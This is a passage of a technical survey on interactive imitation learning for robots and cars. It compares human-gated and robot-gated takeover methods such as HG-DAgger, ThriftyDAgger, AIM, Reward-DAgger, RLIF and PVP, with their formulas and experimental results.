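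The dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations. Each round adds only the steps the person controlled, and the next policy trains on all the data so far, as in DAgger.

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for recognising risky states. The learner is an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained for the same task, and its doubt measures how much their outputs disagree. If their variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. The system records the doubt at each takeover, and the threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values. Kelly and colleagues use only the later takeovers because the policies of those rounds most resemble the finished one.

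Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation by starting the car in difficult positions close to obstacles. The finished policy collided about once every 1,650 metres from positions with doubt below the threshold, and once every 133 metres from positions above it. They did not use the threshold to decide who drove, but proposed that a later system could use it to pass control to a more cautious controller, which is close to letting the learner request help.

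### A kilometre of driving

The driving task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with about 30 metres between obstacles. The policy received seven numbers, including the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane, and chose steering and speed. Behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and gathered up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds.

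In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had begun to spoil the labels. This is plausible because DAgger's $\beta$ started at 0.85 and fell by 15 percent a round, so in the fifth round the person still controlled 44 percent of steps, and control changed hands on about half of all steps. However, the experiment did not measure label quality separately.

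The team then repeated the training on a real MG GS car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car, and a second person, who could see the obstacles, drove with an extra wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button returned it.

In the final test, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. The reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, so one collision against none is almost no evidence of a difference. The six road departures are slightly stronger evidence against cloning. Kelly and colleagues present the results only as a reason for further testing.

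### What the timing of a takeover reveals

HG-DAgger learns from what the driver does after taking over, but not from the timing of the takeover. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that a person leaves the learner alone while its behavior is good enough, even if the person would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it is not.

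On this assumption, most of the learner's run before a takeover counts as good enough, and only the final fraction $\alpha_L$ counts as bad. The first fraction $\alpha_E$ of the takeover may also count as bad, because the person may start from a poor position. All the takeover steps serve as examples to copy.

EIL trains a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the cost of each action, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest estimate. For a threshold $B$, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0, the losses are

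$$\begin{aligned}
\text{good enough:}\quad & \max(0,\;Q(s,a)-B)\\
\text{bad:}\quad & \max(0,\;B-Q(s,a))\\
\text{takeover:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{a'}\max(0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')),
\end{aligned}$$

where $a'$ ranges over the actions that the person did not choose. Suppose a car drifts for fifty images before the driver takes over. With $\alpha_L = 0.2$, the first forty are good enough and the last ten are bad. If $Q$ gives one of the first forty a cost of 0.3, the loss is 0.3. If it gives one of the last ten a cost of $-0.5$, the loss is 0.5. Training therefore raises the estimated cost of the steering that caused the drift, although nobody has said what the right steering was.

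Spencer and colleagues argue that a learner trained only on takeovers learns to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them. A car trained this way might keep drifting to the edge of the road and steering back. In their driving experiments with a human expert, in simulation and on a real robot, their method, EIL, learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. That minute excludes the time the person spent watching, which also produced training data.

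DAgger's guarantee carries over to EIL's combined loss, but the quality of that loss depends on its assumption about timing. People react late, so the fraction of the run marked as bad, $\alpha_L$, has to cover the delay without including good driving. It must be small on long runs, since a tenth of a ten-minute drive is a minute. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the bad stretch as including almost the entire takeover, ending shortly before the person hands back control. *MILE* (2025) replaces fixed rules of this kind with a model of how takeovers arise and how satisfied the person is with the robot.

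### Giving takeovers more weight

Mandlekar and colleagues studied robot tasks with bottlenecks, short stretches where only a precise sequence of actions works, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to take over as the robot enters a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. Takeovers therefore show both where the difficult part is and how to get past it. But they are a small part of the data, so the rest would dominate ordinary training.

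Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps the takeover steps and the autonomous steps in separate datasets and draws half of every training batch from each. If the data contain 50 takeover steps and 1,000 autonomous ones, sampling all steps equally would make takeovers 4.8 percent of each batch. IWR raises their share to 50 percent, which gives each takeover step 20 times the weight of an autonomous step.

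IWR's weighting can change which policy training produces. For example, a change to the policy might lower the average loss on takeover steps by 0.10 and raise it on autonomous steps by 0.01. If every step is equally likely to be sampled, this change raises the total loss by about 0.005, so training steers away from it. Under IWR, the same change lowers the total loss by 0.045. The weighting also makes each clumsy takeover step count 20 times as much as an autonomous one.

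IWR keeps the autonomous steps, which HG-DAgger discards, so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Without them, retraining may change the policy so much that it makes new mistakes in places where nobody has yet taken over.

Mandlekar and colleagues derive this from an objective that the person and the policy improve in turn. Write $\tau$ for a whole run, $R(\tau)$ for its reward, $p_\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy produces it, and $q(\tau)$ for the distribution of runs in the dataset. The objective is

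$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\log R(\tau) + \log p_\pi(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big].$$

The person improves $q$ by taking over where this makes success more likely. Because the policy controls the rest of each run, $q$ stays close to $p_\pi$. Training then fits the policy to $q$, which is behavior cloning on data the person shaped. HG-DAgger and IWR differ in which samples they treat as endorsed by the person.

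In tests of IWR, remote operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. On a threading task and a coffee-making task, policies trained with IWR beat policies trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations. IWR also beat other ways of learning from the takeovers, and the results held across several operators. All of these results come from simulation because pandemic restrictions prevented access to the physical arms.

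### Corrections that leave the policy running

In HG-DAgger and IWR, the person's command replaces the policy's. Some newer methods combine the two. CR-DAgger (Compliant Residual DAgger; Xu, Hou, Liu and Song, 2025) lets the person apply force to the robot while the policy keeps running, so the robot's movement reflects both. "Residual" refers to a policy that adds a correction to the output of an existing policy.

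Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, combine the commands in software. During a takeover, the robot executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{policy}},$$

and the blended action enters the training data. The system computes a separate $\alpha$ for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. Its target value is

$$\alpha = f(S,M)\,f(C,M), \qquad f(w,M) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(w-M-0.5)}},$$

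where $S$ measures how closely the two commands agree in direction, $C$ is the policy's confidence, and $M$ is how hard the person pushes, from 0 to 1. Confidence is high when the current observation resembles the training data. If $S$ and $C$ are both 0.9 and the person pushes gently, with $M = 0.2$, the policy's share is 78 percent. At $M = 0.8$, it is practically zero. The actual $\alpha$ moves halfway to its target at each step, so that control does not shift abruptly.

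Smith and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger on five tasks. Two of the paper's authors supplied all the corrections, over five rounds. The success rates reached were:

| Task | Setting | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowing a can in a cupboard | Real robot | 40% | 70% |
| Scooping almonds into a bag | Real robot | 15% | 50% |
| Preparing coffee | Simulation | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave | Simulation | 5% | 12% |
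| Picking and placing an object | Simulation | About 90% | About 90% |

Each real-robot figure comes from 20 runs, so on the cupboard task BlenDAgger had 14 successes against 8. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The almond result, 10 successes against 3, is stronger evidence of a difference. BlenDAgger was also ahead in every round on both tasks.

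The number of takeover steps and the size of the operators' commands did not differ reliably between the methods, so Smith and colleagues attribute the gain to blending. Changes of control were 57 percent smoother, and the corrected movements stayed closer to those already in the training data. In a separate comparison on the coffee task, BlenDAgger succeeded 27 percent of the time after three rounds, compared with 15 percent for a fixed half-and-half blend and 5 percent for HG-DAgger. The robot took more than a second to follow the person's command under the fixed blend, compared with 0.2 seconds under BlenDAgger.

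Researchers have also begun to use shared control with vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained models that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Hand-in-the-loop* (Smith et al., 2026) adds the person's wrist velocity to the policy's, which amounts to a fixed blend. In a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, the person moves the arm while the policy controls a dexterous hand. They did not compare the method's learning efficiency with that of gated takeovers, so their results don't show whether sharing control is the better way to correct such models.

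### A test of the compounding-error explanation

Most current robot policies use action chunking, predicting several actions at once and executing some of them, sometimes a whole second's worth, before observing again. The number of actions executed between observations is the execution horizon. Researchers usually say a long execution horizon helps by reducing compounding error, since fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to build up. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this against another explanation, that human demonstrators use memory while the policies copying them have almost none.

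A person lining up a difficult push may pause for ten steps and then move. Most policies see only the last one or two camera frames, and these look the same at the first and tenth steps of the pause. Both waiting and moving match the demonstrations, so the policy may wait until time runs out. A policy that executes ten actions in a row is likely to get through the pause, because it makes a new choice at any given ambiguous step only about one time in ten. Zeng and colleagues use the term "non-Markovian" for demonstrators whose actions depend on more than the current state.

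They trained policies with two frames of input on four simulated tasks: fitting a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate execution horizon (the number of actions between observations). With experts that used no memory, mostly hand-written programs, success was highest when the policy took a new observation after every action. When they added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program's behavior on the table-leg task, a longer execution horizon was better again.

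Zeng and colleagues used HG-DAgger to test the compounding-error explanation directly. If long execution horizons help mainly by limiting drift, corrections from states the learner itself reaches should help short-horizon policies most and move the best horizon towards one. On the table-leg task, they started from policies trained on 200 demonstrations by the program, with or without the memory-dependent behavior. They tried execution horizons of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, with separate data for each.

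In each of three rounds, one person reviewed 50 failed runs per policy and marked the first step at which each run went wrong. The simulator returned to that step, and the program completed the task from there. Each round added 40 of these corrections and retrained the policy. The person marked 1,500 runs in total.

The best execution horizon became slightly shorter for the expert without memory and did not noticeably change for the expert with memory. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg, but the robot still hovered over the leg or repeated its alignment without proceeding. Since the corrections came from the same expert, they contained the same ambiguity, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the corrections may even have reinforced it.

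Giving the policy more history shortened the best execution horizon. On the table-leg task, policies that saw 16 or 20 frames did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. On a physical robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best result was 75 percent with two frames, at an execution horizon of 8, and 90 percent with eight frames, at a horizon of 2. Slipping paper into a small bag showed the same pattern, with 80 percent for two frames and 85 percent for eight. Each of these percentages comes from 20 trials, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

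A robot that hovers over a table leg may never have left the demonstrated states, and each of its movements may be one the expert also made. Covariate shift, the usual diagnosis when a policy fails partway through a task, may therefore not explain the failure. In DAgger's guarantee, this kind of failure raises $\epsilon_N$, the loss of the best available policy, because no policy with two frames of input can tell when to stop hovering. Labels from the states the policy reached, the usual remedy, cannot reduce that part of the loss, but a longer history can. Before collecting takeovers, it is worth checking whether failed runs leave the demonstrated states or circle within them.

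Compounding error still matters despite this result. The test was about why long execution horizons help, and HG-DAgger did fix some failures. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy copying the memory-free expert did best at a horizon of four, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to compounding error. Their results also conflict with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which long horizons still helped with a memory-free expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set in that experiment was too small, or that the expert failed too often. The HG-DAgger test used one simulated task and a program as the expert, so extending its result to other tasks or to human corrections is still conjecture.

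### Late takeovers and few operators

Reaction delay did not affect the corrections in Zeng and colleagues' test because the simulator could go back to the first wrong step. On a physical robot, the recording of a correction starts only after a person has noticed the problem and acted. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable wherever a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

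The delay also leaves the steps before each takeover in the autonomous data, and IWR trains the policy to repeat them, though at a low weight. Smith and colleagues used this weighting in their simulated tasks, but on the physical robots, training on the autonomous steps made the policies worse, so they replaced those steps with the original demonstrations. They suggest that the physical robots' autonomous runs were of lower quality. It may therefore be best to keep autonomous steps only when the learner already performs well.

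Smith and colleagues note that a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves, usually supply the corrections in this field, so they also recruited 14 novices, who made corrections with each method in a two-hour session. Blending made the novices faster, but they did not report a lower workload or smoother control. Policies trained on their corrections improved less than those trained on the experts'. On the almond task, the novices' HG-DAgger data reduced full-task success to zero.

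The tasks were also short, with a limit of 30 seconds for the pill task and two minutes for the paper task. Experiments of this length cannot show how well a person would monitor a robot that fails once an hour.

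## Robot experiments in which the learner decides when to ask for help

In HG-DAgger and similar methods, a person watches the learner's entire run, although little of it needs correction. One person can do that for one robot on a two-minute task, but not for a warehouse full of robots or dozens of software agents. With learner gating, the system instead computes a score at each step for how much it needs help, and calls a person only when the score crosses a threshold.

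Each call also has a cost. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the burden on the person during one run as

$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of changes of control, $D$ is the number of actions the person takes, and $L$ is the time that one change of control costs, measured in actions. $L$ is large if the person has to stop other work and walk over to the robot. With $L = 5$, ten takeovers of two actions each cost 120, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost 40. Both give the learner 20 expert actions. A gate therefore needs a good rule for ending takeovers as well as for starting them.

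### Predicted disagreement

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced, trains a second network to predict whether

$$\|\hat\pi(o) - \pi^*(s)\|^2 > \tau ,$$

that is, whether the learner's steering differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. The labels for this network come from recorded expert driving, where both actions are available. After training, it makes its predictions without consulting the expert. Zhang and Cho set $\tau = 0.0025$, a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. In states that the network classifies as unsafe, the expert drives, and only those states enter the training data.

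They tested this in a racing simulator, with a program as the expert. In each of three rounds, SafeDAgger and DAgger trained on the same number of new examples, but DAgger drew its own at random from up to 390,000 states. SafeDAgger's learner improved faster and, after the third round, completed every lap on three unseen tracks without damage. Since both methods used the same amount of data, the choice of states must explain the gain. Even the initial cloned policy drove perfectly when the expert took over on request, which happened 7 percent of the time on empty roads and 11 percent in traffic.

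A program can take over the driving for a thirtieth of a second, which a person cannot do. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend, but one second is short notice for someone busy with another task.

### Doubt among several copies

A given steering error may be harmless on an open road and disastrous beside a wall, so a single $\tau$ is too strict in one place and too loose in the other. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, raise this objection and add a second condition. The learner is an ensemble of networks, and it acts only if

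$$\|\bar a - a^*\|^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the networks' actions, $a^*$ is the expert's action, and $\sigma^2$ is the ensemble's doubt, the variance on which HG-DAgger's risk threshold also builds. The argument for the doubt rule is that a careful expert keeps away from danger, so states unlike the expert's are probably closer to it.

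In a simulated running task, the doubt rule alone produced a better learner than the disagreement rule alone for the same loss in the combined score of learner and expert. In a simpler task of balancing a pendulum, the disagreement rule let the learner act in scattered regions where it matched the expert by coincidence, and these regions were often dangerous. Menda and colleagues were not trying to save the expert's time. Their disagreement rule needs the expert's actual action, so only the doubt rule can run while the expert is absent.

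### Separate thresholds for starting and ending a takeover

SafeDAgger uses a single threshold, so control can switch repeatedly when the score hovers near it. LazyDAgger starts a takeover in the same way but ends it only when the learner's proposed action comes within a smaller threshold of the expert's. The gap between the two thresholds reduces switching. The system can make this second check without prediction because it can compare the two actions directly while the expert is in control. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions during takeovers, as DART does during demonstrations.

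On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger cut changes of control by 46 to 79 percent compared with SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues then had a physical robot smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth, with ten trials per method and no retraining between trials. The cloned policy never finished the task on its own, while the robot finished twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's. Over the ten trials, SafeDAgger's rule produced 53 changes of control and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger's produced 21 and 43. By the burden formula, LazyDAgger puts less burden on the human whenever a change of control counts for more than $9/32$, or about 0.28, of an action.

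### Novelty, risk and a budget of requests

Some states are familiar and still difficult, such as the moment when a gripper closes on a ring. An ensemble may agree there, and a small disagreement with the expert may be enough to cause failure. The same research group addresses this problem in a second method, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, base on two scores. Novelty is the ensemble's variance. Risk is

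$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is a learned estimate of the probability that the learner will reach the goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a discount for goals that are further away. The system requests help if either score exceeds its threshold. It returns control when the risk is low again and the learner's proposed action is close to the person's.

The user chooses a target request rate, and the system sets the thresholds from data. Suppose the target is 1 percent and the learner has visited 2,000 states. The system sets the novelty threshold so that 20 of the 2,000 novelty values lie above it, which might put it at 0.040. It sets the risk threshold for requesting help the same way, at, say, 0.62. The risk threshold for returning control is the median risk, say 0.30. If the learner reaches the ring with a novelty of 0.01 and a risk of 0.70, the novelty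 is below its threshold but the risk is above its own, so the system requests help. The person then keeps control at least until the risk falls below 0.30.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, with a target of 1 percent, the learner asked for help because of novelty at 1.15 percent of steps and because of risk at 0.79 percent. Together, these rates are almost twice the target because the target applies to each rule separately. Someone who wants 1 percent in total would have to divide it between the rules.

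After training on this task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and behavior cloning. Part of the gain may come from having more human data, since the person took about 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger. Limiting the number of requests therefore does not limit how long each takeover lasts. In a cable-routing task on a surgical robot, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger needed similar numbers of human actions and succeeded in 12 and 10 of 15 trials, too small a difference to show which is better.

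In another ThriftyDAgger experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they skipped the game and only watched the robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, against 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger. Constant watching therefore led to little more than half as many completed tasks as responding to ThriftyDAgger's requests, though the sessions lasted only 350 steps.

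### A diffusion policy's denoising loss

Training several copies of a large policy takes a lot of compute. Ensemble variance can also mislead when the expert has more than one good way to act, a case that Menda and colleagues exclude by assumption. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, two copies may disagree even though both are correct.

Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. Training adds noise to expert actions and teaches a network to estimate that noise, with the estimation error as the loss. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) computes the same loss on the action that the policy proposes. A high loss suggests that the action and state are unlike the demonstrations, so the system requests help when the loss exceeds a threshold. This method needs no ensemble because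 it uses the policy's own loss.

### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

A learner's uncertainty normally falls as a state becomes familiar, whether or not it acts correctly there. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead train a score on past disagreements between the learner and the expert. Their method, AIM, fits a function $Q(s,a)$ to the states where the expert has acted. The target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the learner's current action if the two differ by more than a tolerance. A second training term spreads high values back to earlier steps at a discount of 1 percent per step, so a state ten steps before a predicted error scores about 0.90. This is meant to make the robot ask for help before the mistake.

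AIM requests help when a state's score is above the 95th percentile of the learner's recorded states. This threshold falls as the learner improves, so requests become rarer only if new states score lower than the older ones in the record. Cai and colleagues report that requests did become rarer in a small driving test. After 2,000 steps, AIM requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock. After 4,000 steps, it made no requests, while ThriftyDAgger was still making them near both.

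The main tests were a driving simulator, MetaDrive, and a grid world in which the learner must open doors to reach a goal. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of expert attention. The success rates without help were:

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Driving | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Nobody | 33% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% | 20% |
| PVP, another human-gated method | Expert | 62% | 34% |
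| EnsembleDAgger | Learner | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | Learner | 82% | 63% |
| The expert itself | | 84% | 78% |

In the grid world, AIM needed about 400 expert steps, while the other two learner-gated methods used all 2,000. In the driving test, AIM used about 1,900.

The comparison with human gating depends on how one counts effort. Under HG-DAgger, every step uses expert attention, so its driving learner trained for only 2,000 steps, with the expert in control for 900 of them. AIM's learner trained for 7,700 steps because the expert could look away during most of them. This count treats watching as equal in effort to driving and ignores the effort of switching control, which LazyDAgger was designed to reduce. The experts were also neural networks, which never react late or lose track of a situation. Cai and colleagues do not report any detection delay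 or tests with people.

### Reward-DAgger

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) takes its signal to ask for help from outside the policy. A separate pretrained model, Robometer-4B, uses the camera images and the written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. Two rules monitor this estimate using its rank correlation with time, which is +1 if the estimate rises steadily and −1 if it falls steadily.

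- The system requests help if the correlation over the last 75 steps is below −0.9 and progress has dropped by at least 0.05 from its peak in that window, as when the robot drops an object.
- It also requests help if the correlation over the last 225 steps is below 0, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

In simulation, at 20 steps a second, the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds. Neither rule can act before its window is full.

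Li and colleagues first compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and three other detectors on four simulated household tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs in which the robot asked for help and the share of successful runs in which it did not. Reward-DAgger had the highest peak accuracy on every task, at least 96 percent. Because it is hard to say when a failure begins, they timed each request from the start of the run. At a balanced accuracy of at least 90 percent, requests in failed runs came on average 9 to 14 seconds into the 40-second limit. Raising the accuracy to 95 percent delayed them to between 12 and 18 seconds. These times include the period before anything went wrong, so they do not show how long the robot continued after its mistake.

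They then used one setting of the rules, chosen on four simulated tasks, for a physical arm with a large pretrained policy. Each method collected 1,500 steps of human correction in each of two rounds. The success rates without help, from 20 trials each, were:

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
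| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

These add up to 39 successes in 80 trials before training, then 51 with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger. If Reward-DAgger and Diff-DAgger were equally good, a gap of at least seven successes would arise by chance about one time in four, so the ranking is tentative.

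The evidence on human effort is somewhat stronger. Li and colleagues score each method by dividing its success rate with help available by one plus the share of runs with a takeover. A system that succeeds in 90 percent of runs, with takeovers in 40 percent, scores 0.64. After the second round, Reward-DAgger scored between 0.59 and 0.77 on the four tasks, ThriftyDAgger between 0.42 and 0.56, and Diff-DAgger between 0.48 and 0.77. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often asked for help in runs that were going well. For the physical robot, however, these scores depend on an annotator's judgement of whether a person could still have saved the run when the robot asked for help.

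### Confident errors

A learner-gated system collects corrections only where its score is high. If the learner is wrong and the score is low, nobody corrects it, and the next round of training contains no example of the right action in that state. The error can persist through every round. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert labels every state. Under human gating, a person watching the robot may notice the error.

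Ensemble members can all make the same mistake because they learn from much the same data. Menda and colleagues warn that their doubt rule allows arbitrarily large errors in familiar states. A predictor of disagreement between learner and expert can also be wrong. In the cloth-folding test, five of the 20 runs that used such a predictor, including both of LazyDAgger's failures, failed because the system did not ask for help even though the learner's action was far from the expert's. Cai and colleagues describe a similar case in driving, in which a car ahead turned suddenly and the ensemble's doubt did not signal the safety violation that followed. Lowering the threshold helps little in such cases because it first adds requests in states with higher scores.

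ThriftyDAgger uses a learned risk score to help decide when to ask for help. Without the score, its success rate on the ring task fell from 73 to 49 percent. The number of human actions per run fell too, from about 44 to 8, because the score also determines when a takeover ends. The test therefore doesn't show whether the score helps through better-timed requests or through more data. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near states in its training data.

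AIM's score can stay high in a familiar state as long as the learner disagrees with the expert there. To test this, Cai and colleagues looked at states where the expert braked hard or turned sharply. Throughout training, AIM's learner deviated from the expert in a smaller share of these states than EnsembleDAgger's or ThriftyDAgger's. But labels exist only where the expert has already acted, so AIM has to infer errors in states that no takeover has covered from nearby labeled states.

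Reward-DAgger relies on a progress model instead of the learner's confidence. The robot that hovered over a table leg in Zeng and colleagues' experiments might have shown no uncertainty, but its progress would have stalled. The 96 percent accuracy is good evidence for this approach on tasks where failure is visible. The results depend on which progress model is used, though. When Li and colleagues substituted another one, the final success rate fell from 80 to 70 percent on stacking and from 40 to 25 percent on the marker task, again with 20 trials each.

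The robot requests help only after the failure has begun, which Li and colleagues acknowledge makes the method unsuitable where mistakes are dangerous or hard to undo. They suggest adding a model that predicts the result of the robot's next actions, so that the system could request help before carrying them out, but they have not tested this.

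## Experiments that use takeovers as a reward signal

DAgger and the takeover methods built on it train the learner to reproduce the expert's actions, and even with no errors, DAgger only guarantees that the learner will match the expert. This is a limitation in robotics, where people control robot arms through a 3D mouse or a phone and are often slower and clumsier than the arm could be. Similarly, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision prevents a crash, but a learner that copies the driver learns to wait until the last moment to brake.

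People can often recognise a mistake that they could not correct well. The timing of a takeover, which Expert Intervention Learning already uses, reflects that judgement and doesn't depend on how well the person performs afterwards. Reinforcement learning can use the judgement as a reward.

### RLIF: a penalty for causing a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, short for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, made the moment of takeover the only reward:

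$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learner never receives a reward for the task itself. The training data include every step, even those the person controlled. The algorithm estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. It moves each estimate toward $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the learner's policy would choose there.

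In the example of the car that drifts for fifty images before the driver takes over, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the steering at image 50 receives a reward of −1. If no further takeover follows, its value approaches −1. The steering at image 49 receives 0 but leads to image 50, so its value approaches −0.99. The value is about −0.90 ten images before the last one and −0.61 at the first image. If the data also contain a slight left turn that led to no takeover, the value of that turn stays near 0 and the policy shifts toward it. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the drift without anyone choosing how many steps before the takeover to blame, a choice that Expert Intervention Learning requires.

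Luo and colleagues prove a bound for a person who judges the learner by the standard of some reference policy, which may be better than the person's own:

$$J_{\text{opt}} - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\{J_{\text{opt}} - J_{\text{ref}},\; J_{\text{opt}} - J_{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma} .$$

Here $J$ is total discounted reward on the real task, for the best possible policy, the learner, the reference and the person. The person usually takes over when the learner's action is worse by more than $\delta$, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learner's actions differ from the person's or the reference's. The last term resembles DAgger's $uT\epsilon$, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the horizon. In the corresponding bound for DAgger, the first term is just $J_{\text{opt}} - J_{\text{exp}}$, so RLIF's bound is never worse.

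But the theorem does not show that RLIF can far surpass a poor expert. It assumes that neither the reference policy nor the person's own policy would trigger takeovers, and the proof places the learner within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both. The two policies therefore differ by at most twice that amount, which also limits how much better RLIF's bound can be. The evidence for larger gains comes from experiments.

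In simulation, Luo and colleagues used programs of varying skill as experts. For the two locomotion tasks, the scores below are percentages of a strong reference score. For the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen to a target position, they are success rates.

| Task | Expert's level | HG-DAgger | RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 110 | 80 | 109 |
| Hopper | 15 | 25 | 108 |
| Walker2d | 110 | 54 | 109 |
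| Walker2d | 20 | 12 | 103 |
| Pen | 90 | 73 | 88 |
| Pen | 10 | 29 | 64 |

Behavior cloning on the starting data, with no corrections, scored 65 on Hopper. HG-DAgger's learner scored lower than that after training on the poor expert's corrections. RLIF's learner did far better than the expert who corrected it.

But these simulated experts, though bad at acting, were very good at judging when to take over. They used a separate value function for this, and RLIF's results depended heavily on its quality. With the level-20 expert on Walker2d, RLIF scored 103 when the value function came from a near-optimal policy, 67 when it came from a mediocre one, 34 when it came from a very poor one, and 19 when takeovers happened at random moments. RLIF thus needs a good judge instead of a skilled expert, and a good judge is easier to find only if people can recognise mistakes they can't correct.

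Two tests on a physical arm used a human judge. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in all 20 trials after six rounds of training. The training took about 20 minutes, including resets and computation. The robot also learned to hook and unfold a cloth, with 95 percent success after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the person had little chance to lose concentration.

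### Proxy Value Propagation: scoring both actions

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding the learner for the person's actions failed to teach the policy anything useful, however much help it received. The update needs to know the next state, so a reward can only go with an action that was carried out. The person's actions could therefore earn +1, but the learner's actions that the person replaced could not earn −1. As a result, the policy learned to behave badly, because this kept the person in control and earning rewards.

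Their method, PVP, sets the values of the two actions directly instead. At each step of a takeover, the system records the person's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the learner would have taken. The loss on that step is

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2 ,$$

and a second loss applies to all steps, with or without a takeover:

$$\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2 .$$

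Neither loss includes a reward. The second spreads the +1 and −1 labels to states where nobody took over. If the driver takes over at image 51 and steers left when the learner would have gone straight, the first loss pulls the value of steering left toward 1 and that of going straight toward −1, so the policy moves toward the left turn. This gives the learner a direct comparison between two actions, as does the preference training that some driving researchers apply to takeovers.

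The best action at image 51 now has a value near 1, so the second loss sets the target for the steering at image 50 to about 0.99. PVP teaches the learner to correct its position at the point of takeover, but this loss gives a high value to the steering that led there. In RLIF, the same steering has a value of −1.

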